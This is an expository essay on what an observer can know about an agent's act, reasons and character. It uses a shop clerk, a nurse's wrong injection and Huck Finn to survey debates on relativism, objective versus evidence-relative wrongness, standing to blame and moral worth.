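# Attributor and subject in moral judgement: what an observer can know of an agent's character

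## Attributor and subject: the two roles in a moral judgement

A moral judgement involves two parties. The attributor judges that somebody acted rightly or wrongly, or has a good or bad character. The subject is the agent whose conduct or character the attributor judges. In a courtroom, the juror is an attributor and the defendant is a subject. In moral attribution, the attributor applies a moral term, such as "wrong", "blameworthy" or "honest", to an act or an agent.

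The attributor and the subject have different information, often want different things from the verdict, and may hold different moral standards. Ethics, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the psychology of how people perceive one another each deal with part of this difference. Much of the difference concerns the subject's mind. Most attributors are observers, meaning that their only evidence is what the subject says and does. A wife of thirty years is an observer of her husband, though she has far more evidence than a stranger. The reader of a philosophical example is not an observer, because the example usually states what the agent knew and wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out that such examples have an omniscient narrator, while real blame depends on fallible judgements about "the obscure motivations of other human beings".

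The terms "attributor" and "subject" come from epistemology. When somebody says "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago", the speaker is the attributor and Smith is the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) uses these terms to explain contextualism, the view that the meaning of such a sentence depends partly on the attributor's situation. Thomas (2023), in *On the criteria of the imitation for the artificial intelligent systems*, brought a "subject-ascriber distinction" into the discussion of moral attribution to analyse tests of whether a machine can pass for a human in moral matters. Psychologists tend to write "perceiver" for the attributor and "actor" or "target" for the subject.

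### The clerk and the customer

Suppose a customer owes eight pounds at a corner shop and, in a hurry, hands over two ten-pound notes folded together. The clerk unfolds them, says "You've given me one too many", passes the spare note back with the change and serves the next person.

The customer sees the note come back, hears the words, and can see the camera above the till, two people waiting and a manager stacking shelves within earshot. The customer cannot see the clerk's reasons. Perhaps the clerk thought that the money belonged to somebody else, worried about the camera, or knew that the till had to balance at closing time. The customer also cannot tell what the clerk noticed, and a clerk who never noticed the camera cannot have acted out of fear of it. The customer does not see what the clerk would have done in an empty shop, either.

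A field experiment in Poland staged a similar scene. Koscielniak, Marciniak and Doliński (2024), in *COVID-19 masks and limited number of shoppers*, sent research assistants into 216 grocery shops of one chain in and around Poznań. Each assistant took an ice cream that cost 2.30 złoty, put down 3.30, said "Exact change!" and walked away slowly enough for the seller to count the coins. The researchers recorded whether the seller called the assistant back. The odds that the seller returned the extra złoty were more than three times as high when other customers were in the shop (odds ratio 3.44, 95% confidence interval 1.90 to 6.20).

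The finding needs some care because the researchers randomly assigned shops to a masked or an unmasked customer but did not control whether bystanders were present, so shops with other customers in them may have differed in other ways. The research assistants also knew the hypotheses. Still, if bystanders make sellers more honest, then some of the sellers who returned the coin in front of a queue would have kept it in an empty shop, and the customer can't identify those sellers from a single returned coin.

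### Four judgements that people run together

The opposite case is useful too. Suppose that the clerk keeps the second note, and that the customer discovers the loss at home. The customer might now think any of the following:

1. Keeping the note was wrong.
2. The clerk is to blame for keeping it.
3. The clerk kept it for a bad reason.
4. The clerk is a dishonest person.

Each of these four thoughts requires more evidence about the clerk's mind than the one before it, though in an angry moment they feel like one.

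The customer needs hardly any such evidence to judge that keeping the note was wrong. The note belonged to the customer, the shop had no claim on it, and the clerk did not give it back. This judgement uses "wrong" in a thin sense, in which an act can break a moral requirement whatever the agent knew at the time. The usual distinction between wrongdoing and blameworthiness relies on that sense, since an excuse is supposed to clear the agent of blame without making the act any less wrong.

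Blame requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that a blameworthy agent must have certain capacities for control, practical reasoning and moral understanding, and must have exercised them on the occasion. Ignorance can also excuse an agent, though how much the agent must have known is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes debates over whether blameworthiness requires awareness of doing wrong and whether responsibility for a consequence requires having foreseen it. For the customer, the main question is whether the clerk noticed the second note at all.

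An observer can mistake a cashier's carelessness for dishonesty. *Bagels at work* describes research by Thomas Gabor and colleagues, who bought a newspaper for 30 cents, paid with a dollar bill and wandered out as if they had forgotten the change. Sixteen percent of cashiers let them go without it. In another study reported in the same text, carelessness or sloppiness explained more than three-fifths of the cases in which a customer did not get the change, and dishonesty explained the rest. At those rates, a customer who always concluded that the cashier was a thief would be wrong more often than not, though a careless cashier may still deserve some blame for being careless.

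If the customer then learns that the clerk did notice, knew whose money it was and could easily have spoken up, that settles blame in any ordinary case, but not the clerk's reason. The clerk may have wanted the ten pounds, or disliked the customer, or needed to cover a shortage that the manager would otherwise have taken out of the clerk's wages. The customer can establish blame just by ruling out excuses, but to establish the reason must also find out which consideration actually moved the clerk. Some accounts of blame narrow this gap. Pamela Hieronymi, for instance, takes blame to be a judgement that the agent has shown ill will, which already concerns the agent's attitude. But greed and spite can both amount to ill will, so the customer may be sure of the ill will without knowing which of them motivated the clerk.

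Judging character is a further step, because character concerns lasting dispositions, meaning what a person tends to notice, care about and act on. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle took justice to be a state of character that disposes people to do what is just and to wish for it. So a single act can mislead. In *Book 5*, a man who commits adultery knowingly, but from a momentary passion and without deliberate purpose, acts unjustly but is not an unjust man. Aristotle later adds that wounding somebody or delivering a bribe is easy and in anyone's power, but doing so as the result of a certain state of character is neither. He compares this to medicine, which consists in using the knife or the drug in a certain way, not merely in using it. On this view, a customer who wants to call the clerk dishonest needs to know why the clerk kept the note and whether the clerk regularly acts for reasons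 of that kind.

The same series of judgements can be made about the clerk who gives the note back: returning it was right, the clerk deserves credit, the clerk did it for a good reason, and the clerk is honest. People seem to move from the first judgement to the last with less scrutiny when the act is good. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental states*, a review of research on how far moral judgements depend on the agent's mind, that blame drops sharply when a harmful outcome was beyond the agent's control, while praise does not drop in the same way when a helpful outcome was. They suggest that blame is risky, since it can provoke retaliation, and that praise carries little risk. Motives do affect praise once people know them, but a customer who has just got ten pounds back has little reason to ask about the clerk's.

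### What the psychology does to this order

The order above describes what a well-founded judgement requires, but real attributors depart from it, first in how they use the word "wrong". Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgements of wrongness rested mainly on the agent's mental states, while judgements of blame and punishment rested on both mental states and whether the agent had caused harm. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, drew a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English and found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. Everyday use of "wrong" also depends on the agent's reasons. In Malle's example, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. So if the customer says "that was wrong" in the ordinary sense, she or he has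 probably already assumed that the clerk saw the note and kept it on purpose. The thin sense of "wrong" is closer to what Malle classes separately as a norm judgement, which holds that something is forbidden or permissible.

Accidents are harder to explain because the order can seem to reverse. Cushman and later co-workers proposed that people judge an unintended harm not wrong, since the agent had no culpable state of mind, but still blame the agent somewhat for causing it. Much of this blame may come from suspected negligence. Kupfer and colleagues cite work showing that people infer more carelessness when the harm is severe, and "you should have been more careful" is still a claim about what the agent attended to. But severe outcomes also raised the penalties people wanted even after the researchers controlled for perceived negligence, which looks like a response to the damage alone. This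 suggests that attributors often blame without knowing as much about the agent's mind as the order requires, though it gives no reason to think that they can establish blame with less knowledge.

In other experiments, people judged the act and the agent's character separately. In one that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants thought it right to kill one person to save others but still thought badly of an agent who wanted to do the killing. In another, participants judged a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with their own likeness to have a worse character than one who asked for a cash bonus, though they judged neither request wrong. People are less good at using an agent's state of mind only as evidence of character, because they also let their view of the person shape what they take the state of mind to be. Mark Alicke's participants read about a driver who caused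 an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary gift or cocaine. The act and its outcome were the same, but participants attributed more recklessness or selfishness to the driver with the cocaine.

Most of these studies gave participants short written stories or other simplified material, a limitation that Kupfer and colleagues stress. Cues to what a real wrongdoer intended are often subtle and ambiguous, and people whose attention is strained tend to judge by the outcome. The results therefore show how attributors use facts about a person's mind when they are given those facts. The customer at the till has to infer them and will probably do worse.

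### One person in both roles

The same person can be both attributor and subject, like a clerk who pockets the note and lies awake over it that night. Philosophers who identify blame with an emotion treat guilt as blame directed at oneself, alongside the resentment or indignation that people direct at others. Self-blame can also change how other attributors ought to respond. Angela Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that if someone already reproaches herself for a bad attitude and is trying to change it, others may have no grounds for adding their own reproach.

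Skill in one role does not carry over to the other. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, distinguish making a moral attribution from performing a morally relevant action. They give the example of a person who correctly says that Mr X did a good thing in helping Mr Y, but who never helps anybody. Similarly, a clerk who steals from the till may judge a colleague's theft correctly. There is still something wrong with the clerk condemning the colleague, who may well answer, "Who are you to talk?" According to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's analysis, that answer challenges the critic's right to make the criticism but leaves open whether the criticism is sound.

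The hypocrite's case raises the general question of what an attributor's own position adds to the verdict. Some of what it adds looks like distortion. In a study cited by Kupfer and colleagues, strongly partisan Americans who learned that a violation was accidental, or that the agent had a good reason for it, reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Closeness to the subject also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge the same misdeed less wrong when a friend or relative commits it. Malle describes an experiment on a theft of clothing worth $1,000 in which closeness changed how bad the act seemed but not how wrong people judged it to be. Such experiments cannot settle the philosophical question of whether an attributor's standards and information ever properly belong in the verdict or always distort it.

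The attributor's position also hides some things about the subject. The customer has only an act, a sentence and a setting to go on. That may be enough to judge that the clerk did the right thing, but it is much less clear whether it could ever be enough to judge the clerk's reasons or character. The answer may differ for a stranger passing through and for someone who has worked the next till for ten years.

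## Whose standards and whose information decide that an act was wrong

Suppose the clerk keeps the customer's second ten-pound note, and everyone in the clerk's family believes that a customer who doesn't count the money has given it away. The customer grew up with the opposite rule. They agree on every fact about the note, so their quarrel seems to be about whose rule applies. In other quarrels, the two parties share a rule but have different information, as when a coroner finds out what was in a syringe but the nurse who used it didn't know.

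### The clerk's rule or the customer's

The philosopher David Lyons distinguished two kinds of ethical relativism in a 1976 paper. According to agent's-group relativism, an act is right if and only if it conforms to the norms of the agent's own group. According to appraiser's-group relativism, a moral judgement is valid only when it fits the norms of the judging person's own group. Lyons's "agent" is the subject, and his "appraiser" is the attributor.

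Under agent's-group relativism, the clerk did nothing wrong. The customer who thinks otherwise is mistaken, because only the family's rule bears on the act. Under appraiser's-group relativism, the customer's judgement that the clerk acted wrongly and the clerk's brother's judgement that the clerk did not are both valid.

Critics call the appraiser version incoherent because it seems to allow a true contradiction, since it counts both the customer and the brother as right when one denies exactly what the other affirms. The agent version is safer because it normally applies one set of norms to each act. But MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* include Lyons's warning that an agent can belong to several groups. If the clerk's church forbids what the family allows, the agent version has the same problem.

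Lyons accepted that both judgements could be justified, just as two people with different evidence can be justified in making opposite forecasts of rain. But at most one of the forecasts is correct, so showing that both judgements are justified in this way does not help a relativist.

The relativist can instead reinterpret the sentences. Perhaps the customer means "keeping the note broke my group's rules" and the brother means "keeping the note did not break my group's rules". Both claims can be true, but then they do not contradict each other. The analysis also has trouble explaining agreement, because two people from different groups who both condemned the clerk would be making different claims. If the relativist replies that the customer and the brother still have conflicting attitudes, Lyons answers that a moral attitude rests on a belief that the act was wrong, and that on the relativist's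 analysis these beliefs do not conflict. This answer seems hasty, because the customer wants the clerk to hand the note back and the brother wants the clerk to keep it, and they cannot both have their way, whatever their sentences mean.

Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, tried to avoid the contradiction by restricting who can properly judge whom. He argued that a moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or some mental defect. He believed that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and have made no such error, and that the demand not to kill therefore does not apply to them. On his account, a relativist who calls an act wrong presupposes that the speaker, the audience and the agent all accept the relevant morality. Two relativists who argue about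 whether cruelty to animals is wrong therefore really disagree, as long as they share a morality. If they find that they don't, they have to stop making judgements that presuppose a shared one.

Harman's view has a serious drawback. A customer who learned about the family's rule could no longer say simply that the clerk acted wrongly, and a murdered man's relatives could not say it of the killer. Lyons, discussing an earlier statement of Harman's view, suggested a less drastic explanation of why people sometimes hold back from condemning those who reject their morality. They may think that condemnation would have no effect, or that it is unfair to judge people by standards they do not share. Tilley (1995), in *Two Kinds of Moral Relativism*, adds that somebody with sufficiently strange motives may be subject to no moral demands at all, rather than to different ones. In that case there could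 still be a single true morality that does not bind everyone. The clerk's family is a better example for Harman than the killer, because it plainly has moral rules.

### A model from the theory of knowledge

Epistemologists have a similar dispute about the word "know". In a case of Stewart Cohen's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith looks at his itinerary at Los Angeles airport and says he knows that his flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting at the Chicago airport, overhear him. They worry that the itinerary contains a misprint, and they agree that Smith doesn't really know.

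Attributor contextualists hold that Smith can truly say he knows about the stopover while Mary and John truly say he doesn't. Mary and John have more to lose from a mistake, so "know" requires a stronger epistemic position in their conversation than in Smith's. Subject-sensitive invariantists hold that the subject's practical situation matters instead. If little depends on the stopover for Smith, and an itinerary is good enough evidence for someone in his situation, he knows, and Mary and John are wrong to deny it however much they stand to lose.

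Contextualism resembles appraiser's-group relativism, and the subject-sensitive view resembles agent's-group relativism. But the likeness is limited, because Smith and Mary disagree about how much evidence is enough, while the customer and the brother disagree about what a person may do.

Contextualists also have to explain why speakers don't notice that the word's requirements change with context. If one person calls Kansas flat and another points to a small rise in the road, they soon see that they meant different things by "flat" and stop arguing. But people who hear the contextualist account of "know" often go on thinking that Smith and Mary contradict each other. If the customer and the brother heard the same account of "wrong", they would probably also go on thinking that they disagree.

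Brogaard (2008), in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, gives further evidence that "wrong" doesn't work like "tall" or "flat". In her example, John says that female infibulation is wrong, visits a country where it is routine, and comes home thinking that it is not wrong. When Mary reminds him of his earlier remark, he says that he was mistaken, not that he was right by the standards he had then. By contrast, a speaker who calls Michael Jordan tall for a man, and later says he is not tall for a basketball player, has no reason to retract the first remark.

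Brogaard's solution, which she calls perspectivalism, keeps the content of "wrong" constant and makes the truth of a claim that an act is wrong depend on a judge, who by default is the speaker. She compares it to a view about tense, on which "John is hungry" expresses the same claim at noon and at two o'clock, though it may be true only at noon. Similarly, the customer and the brother dispute a single claim, which is true by the customer's standards and false by the brother's. John withdraws his earlier remark because he now assesses the same claim by new standards.

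Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane developed a more radical relativism, on which even a particular utterance is true or false only relative to whoever assesses it. On Brogaard's view, the customer's utterance is true no matter who assesses it, because the customer is the speaker. This view fits better with standard theories of meaning, but it makes the brother's denial true in the same way. Brogaard acknowledges that both theories make moral truth relative to somebody's standards, which is what worried traditional moral philosophers.

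People judge their opponents' moral claims by their own standards, a habit that Björnsson (2019), in *Contextualism in Ethics*, contrasts with talk about height. If Alexander calls a seven-year-old tall, meaning tall for her age, nobody corrects him on the grounds that she is short beside an adult. One explanation for the habit is that people overlook how far their opponents' moral standards differ from their own. Another is that moral judgements guide behaviour and public attitudes, so people have a practical interest in assessing everyone's judgements by the standards they want upheld. On this second explanation, the customer and the brother disagree about what to do, even if they dispute no proposition. J. David Velleman makes a similar point in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* about two African peoples, the Kikuyu and the Mbuti, who disagree in practice over how to treat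 young women, though for a relativist they do not disagree about the truth of any proposition.

Björnsson cites experiments that bear on both explanations. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people are less inclined to call one side of a moral dispute incorrect the further apart the two sides' outlooks are. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe found that even then, people still say the two sides disagree. Together, these findings fit the idea of a practical disagreement quite well, though Björnsson considers it an open question whether any of the contextualist explanations succeeds.

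### The universalist answer

A universalist holds that if keeping the note was wrong, it was wrong because the money belonged to somebody else who had not agreed to part with it. That reason does not depend on the clerk's rule or the customer's, or on the family's approval or the customer's anger. William Frankena's principle of universalizability, which Harman quotes to dispute it, captures part of this idea. Under the principle, anyone who judges an act right is committed to judging right any other act that is like it in the relevant respects.

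Customs can still matter to a universalist as facts about the situation. People ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, and one principle about following the local rule explains both. Likewise, if every buyer in a market knows that traders keep any overpayment, a trader who keeps one may do nothing wrong, because the buyers have accepted the risk. The clerk's family rule doesn't have that effect, because the customer had never heard of it.

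Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, treats relativism as a rival to theories such as utilitarianism. Utilitarians think that right and wrong depend on well-being, while relativists think that they depend on what people think, whether those people are the speaker, the agent or the appraiser. On this view, relativists face the awkward question of why the family's opinion should make it acceptable for the customer to lose ten pounds. It is also awkward for universalists to explain how people find out which standard is correct for everyone, and why so many careful people have failed to agree on it.

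The choice between these theories changes less in practice than one might expect. A universalist customer can only judge by the standards he or she accepts, but has a reason to treat the family's dissent as a possible sign of error. Harman kept half of Frankena's principle, accepting that if it is all right for him to do something, it cannot be wrong for anybody else in his situation. So even a relativist of his kind can't permit himself what he condemns in others in the same situation.

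### The doer and the viewer

So far, the attributor and the subject have disagreed because they had different standards. Sen (1992) argued in *Objectivity and Position* that they may rightly evaluate an outcome differently even when they share the same values. He takes the example of a murder that person A commits and person B does not, and asks whether A and B must regard the resulting state of affairs as equally bad.

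Sen responds to an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on the value of their consequences. Most people think it worse to kill somebody than to fail to prevent a murder by somebody else. Yet either way one person is dead and somebody has committed murder, so consequentialists seem unable to explain the difference. Sen replies that the objection assumes that everyone must evaluate the consequences without regard to their own position. The state of affairs includes the killing, and the killer must evaluate it as the person who did it. Macbeth therefore has reason to view Duncan's death differently from the way others can, and Othello is not free to view Desdemona's death as a visitor might.

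Sen holds that a judgement can depend on the observer's position and still be objective. The moon looks small from the earth, and anyone else standing there can confirm it. Similarly, anyone in Macbeth's position would have the same reason to be horrified at what he had done.

Sen had earlier defended a similar idea with an analogy to Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, objected that the analogy fails. The two viewers of Everest judge it differently because different patterns of light reach them. But suppose Jones's son breaks a leg, and Jones thinks this worse than his neighbour Smith does. Both men are considering the same broken leg, and Regan could find no difference, like the one in the light, that would make both of them right.

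Regan also doubted that an evaluation tied to a viewpoint could explain why an act is right, as consequentialists need it to. If an outcome is good from Jones's viewpoint and bad from Smith's, one can still ask why Jones should act on his own viewpoint rather than Smith's. Answering that everyone should act on their own viewpoint only restates the theory.

Another practical difficulty is that it would often be wrong to give sincere moral advice. Suppose that each parent should favour his own child, and that Jones, who can help either his child Tommy or Smith's child, but not both, asks Smith for advice. Smith knows that Jones ought to help Tommy, but he would produce the best outcome from his own viewpoint by telling Jones to help Smith's child.

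Regan admitted that his argument was weaker against what he took to be Sen's intended view, that goodness is always goodness from some viewpoint. Macbeth is also a better example for Sen than Jones, because Macbeth committed the murder, whereas Jones is only related to the boy who was hurt. Even so, Sen's argument doesn't support two conflicting verdicts on the act. Macbeth and a viewer who shares his values can agree that the murder was wrong and differ only in how they should regard a world that contains it. Regan came closest to Sen's idea when he said that Jones ought to care more about the boy's leg than Smith does, and a similar claim may be enough to describe Macbeth.

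### What the nurse could have known

Now suppose everyone accepts the same standards. A nurse takes a vial labelled as the prescribed painkiller, checks the label against the patient's chart and gives the injection. The pharmacy had filled the vial with a different drug, and the patient dies. Did the nurse act wrongly?

The answer depends on which information "wrongly" refers to. The injection was wrong given the facts, because it killed the patient, but not given the nurse's evidence or beliefs. Evidence and beliefs differ if the liquid was visibly cloudy and the nurse did not look at it. They also differ if a malicious nurse misreads the label, mistakes the painkiller for a poison and injects it to kill the patient, who feels better as a result. The verdicts below are based only on what the drug does, or could be expected to do, to the patient.

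| Case | Given the facts | Given the evidence | Given the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong drug, in a vial that looks normal | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| The wrong drug, visibly cloudy, and the nurse does not look | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| The right drug, which the nurse takes for poison | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

Philosophers call an act objectively wrong when it is wrong given the facts. They use "subjectively wrong" for both of the other kinds, which causes some confusion. In *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, Björnsson and Finlay (2010) list G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson among those who tie what an agent ought to do to the facts, and H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross among those who tie it to the evidence.

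A defender of Moore can say that the nurse tried to do what was objectively right and failed through no fault of her own. A case Frank Jackson published in 1991 blocks that reply. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. Clearly the doctor should prescribe A. But the doctor knows that A is not the best choice given the facts, because either B or C is better. To have any chance of making the objectively best choice, the doctor would have to risk killing the patient. Unlike the nurse, the doctor who prescribes A is not mistaken about anything. So the objective sense of "ought" cannot be the one that guides a careful person.

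Björnsson and Finlay discuss a case with the same structure and add an adviser. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and water is rising. The agent has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft would save all ten, blocking the other would drown all ten, and blocking neither would drown only the deepest miner. The expected number of survivors is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 if the agent blocks one shaft and 9 if the agent blocks neither. On this evidence, the agent ought to leave both shafts open.

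The adviser, unlike the agent, knows that an attempt to block shaft A would fail but still let nine miners survive wherever they were, and that leaving both shafts open would save everyone in A but drown everyone in B. On the adviser's information, the expected number of survivors is 9 for trying to block A and 5 for each of the other two options. "You ought to block A" is then good advice, though the adviser doesn't know where the miners are either. This advice follows neither from the agent's evidence nor from all the facts.

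Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane object that if the agent and the adviser are talking about different information, the adviser is not answering the agent's question. Björnsson and Finlay reply that an agent deciding what to do wants to know what is best given something like the fullest information obtainable before time runs out, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to look for more. An adviser's knowledge therefore counts if the agent can get it in time, whereas an inquest's findings about a vial always come too late for the nurse.

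An attributor with hindsight can still describe the case correctly. In Björnsson's example, an onlooker watches a man in a maze from above. The onlooker may truly say both that the man ought to turn left, though he has no way of knowing it, and that he ought to turn right given what he knows. People rarely add these qualifications. "The nurse should not have given that injection" is true given the facts, but somebody who has just learned what was in the vial can easily take it to mean that the nurse had good reason not to give it. A crooked label then looks like a warning, even if nurses handle crooked labels every night without harm.

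The attributor may also confuse the evidence available to an agent with what the agent believed. Because the cloudy liquid was visible, the attributor may conclude that the nurse saw it and went ahead anyway, which would be much worse than carelessness. People also tend to infer more carelessness from more severe harm, as Kupfer and colleagues reported, which compounds the error. One check is to ask whether the nurse would have seemed careless with the same vial, label and routine on a night when the drug was the right one. A death can be evidence of carelessness while its cause is unknown, but once the inquest has traced the death to the pharmacy, it adds little to the case against the nurse.

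Each kind of wrongness matters for a different purpose. To prevent another death, the hospital has to know what was wrong given the facts. To judge whether the nurse should have acted differently that night, an attributor has to consider the evidence available at the time. Blame depends partly on the nurse's beliefs, and on motives that may stay hidden. But a sincere belief is not always an excuse, since the nurse may be to blame for not having checked it.

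### Who may accuse the nurse

Suppose the liquid was cloudy, and a colleague who never inspects vials condemns the nurse for not inspecting this one. The accusation is true, but the nurse can reply, "You never look yourself." If the accuser is instead the ward manager, who had told the staff to skip the inspection to save time, the nurse can reply, "You told us to." The colleague is a hypocrite, and the manager is something like an accomplice. Philosophers call the right to condemn "standing", and G. A. Cohen distinguished these two ways a critic can lose it.

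The manager's case is more complicated because the instruction may partly excuse the nurse, which would affect the verdict. But an accomplice's accusation can be out of place even when there is no excuse. If two people plan a burglary together as equals and one later denounces the other for it, the denunciation is true and the other burglar is fully to blame, but the accuser is in no position to make it.

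Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of standing affects only what a person may say. If blame is mainly a judgement, it is easy to accept Cohen's view that the criticism may still be sound. The colleague, having seen the cloudy vial, can hardly be required not to believe that the nurse should have looked. R. Jay Wallace, who takes blame to involve attitudes such as resentment, finds a fault in the hypocrite's attitude even if the hypocrite never expresses it. Someone who resents others for acts that he or she also commits, but without self-reproach, treats them as less entitled to be free of blame. Macalester Bell doubts that blame requires this kind of standing, since a hypocrite's criticism may still teach the wrongdoer something or register a protest.

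Much of this dispute depends on what blame is. Wallace's point concerns the colleague's resentment and does not weaken the support for the colleague's belief that the nurse acted wrongly. Harman's relativism might allow a stronger conclusion. If calling an act wrong presupposes that the speaker accepts the relevant standard, then a colleague who has never really accepted the rule about inspecting vials cannot properly call the nurse's act wrong. But many hypocrites do accept the rules they break, or apply them more leniently to themselves, so this would disqualify only some of them.

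The manager's lack of standing is a poor reason for an inquest to ignore the manager's account, because an accomplice often knows better than anyone what happened. But the inquest has reason to check that account against other evidence, since the manager stands to gain if the nurse takes all the blame.

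## Why right conduct does not show a good motive

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates's companion Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd in Lydia takes a ring from a corpse and finds that it can make him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, repeating what he says most people believe, claims that a just man with such a ring would soon behave like an unjust one, because people act justly only for fear of getting caught.

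Glaucon then compares two lives. The perfectly unjust man commits the greatest wrongs and enjoys the greatest reputation for justice, and he speaks well enough to talk his way out of trouble if a crime comes to light. The perfectly just man does nothing wrong, but everyone thinks him wicked, and he is whipped, tortured and finally impaled. Glaucon takes away the just man's good name because a man who seems just receives honours and gifts, and then nobody can tell whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the rewards.

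Glaucon makes this remark only to prepare for asking Socrates to show that justice is worth having in itself, but it describes the main difficulty for an observer. The ring hides the shepherd's deeds, so anyone who saw everything he did would not be fooled. But a man who acts justly for the sake of honours may have no bad deeds to hide.

### The honest shopkeeper

Kant discussed a case of this second kind in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now better known as the *Groundwork*. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. His customers get honest service, but honesty is also good for trade, so it does not show that he acts on principle. Velleman explains the point with two shopkeepers who both give correct change, so their conduct looks the same to an observer. One wants to attract more customers. The other would prefer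 to cheat them and refrains only because duty forbids it. Kant thought that only the second shopkeeper's act had moral worth, which is the credit an agent earns for a right act and depends on why the agent did it.

Kant went further in the book's second chapter, arguing that experience can never establish with complete certainty that anyone, including oneself, has acted from duty alone. Somebody who has made a great sacrifice may search his own mind, find no motive except duty that could have been strong enough, and still be unable to rule out a hidden impulse of self-love. Psychologists have since run experiments on how well people know their own motives.

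This claim concerns only certainty about whether an act was done purely from duty. A customer usually wants to know something more modest, such as whether the shopkeeper would still charge a fair price if cheating were better for business. The customer may be able to get good evidence about that without knowing that self-interest played no part.

Hume also looked behind the act, holding in his *Treatise* that an action counts as virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality in the person. An act that comes from nothing constant in the agent does not affect whether others love or hate that agent, and Hume thought it irrelevant to moral judgement. He would therefore ask about the shopkeeper's lasting character rather than, as Kant does, the principle he acted on this time.

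Calling acts signs makes the observer's task look less hopeless. Smoke is a sign of fire even though it occasionally comes from a smoke machine, and fair prices could be a sign of honesty in the same way. But suppose a mean man jumps into a canal to save a child, on an impulse he has never felt before and will never feel again. If the impulse reflects nothing lasting in him, Hume's view seems to give him no credit for the rescue, which is hard to accept.

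### What gives a right act moral worth

Arpaly's *Moral Worth* opens with Madame Bovary, who for a time sews clothes for the poor, sends wood to women in childbirth and feeds tramps in her kitchen. Flaubert does not admire her for this and describes her as indulging in excessive charity. Giving soup to tramps is not wrong, so whatever her charity lacks must lie in her reasons. Philosophers broadly agree on this but disagree about which reasons would have earned her credit.

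Much of the disagreement has centred on an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. His conscience torments him until he sets off in the canoe to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he cannot give Jim up. He says the man is white, lets them think there is smallpox on board, and paddles back feeling that he has done wrong.

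Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit. After weeks in Jim's company, Huck has come to respond to him as a person and a friend, and it would be wrong to hand Jim over because he is a person. Huck responds to the right reason without recognising it as a moral one. Arpaly thinks the amount of credit also depends on how deeply the agent cares. Someone who would go on helping others through a severe depression cares more than someone who helps only when life is going well.

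Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that a right act has moral worth when the reasons that moved the agent are the reasons that make the act right. If Jim's humanity moved Huck to lie, the lie has moral worth on her account too. But Markovits gives less weight to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In one of her examples, a fanatical dog-lover risks his life to rescue strangers, though he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the same moment. She thinks this does not reduce the moral worth of the rescue.

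Paulina Sliwa disagrees with both of them about what Huck lacks. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, she argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the act is right. Huck is convinced that he is doing wrong, so his lie does not meet this condition, however good-hearted it was. The condition is attractive because it excludes luck. A boy who follows his affections against his moral judgement does the right thing only if his affections happen to favour it, and the same kind of affection might lead another boy to lie to protect a murderer.

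The requirement of knowledge is still in dispute. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, challenges it with cases in which a well-grounded belief is true only by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. Suppose a conscientious woman asks a wise friend what she ought to do, and the friend misspeaks and happens to name the right act. The woman does not know that the act is right, but it is hard to see why the friend's slip should reduce her credit. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, defends the requirement against Sinhababu. Robison (2019), in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Moral Responsibility and Respect*, tries to exclude luck without requiring such knowledge. He argues that a right act has moral worth to the extent that a reliable connection to what is right explains it, provided that the agent's values secure that connection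 by shaping what the agent notices. On his view, the agent need not be aware of the features that make the act right.

On each account, an observer has to find out something different. Jim, hiding in the water beside the raft, hears Huck lie for him. On Markovits's account, Jim would have to know what moved Huck to lie, which could have been concern for Jim, fear of the armed men or embarrassment at looking like an informer. On Arpaly's, he would also need some idea of how strong the concern was. Knowing that Huck had set out to betray him would help, but Jim had waved him off as a true friend and did not know this. On Sliwa's, he would have to know whether Huck thought the lie was right. Jim would naturally assume so and would be mistaken. On Robison's, he would have to look for a pattern, because a single lie cannot show that Huck is reliable.

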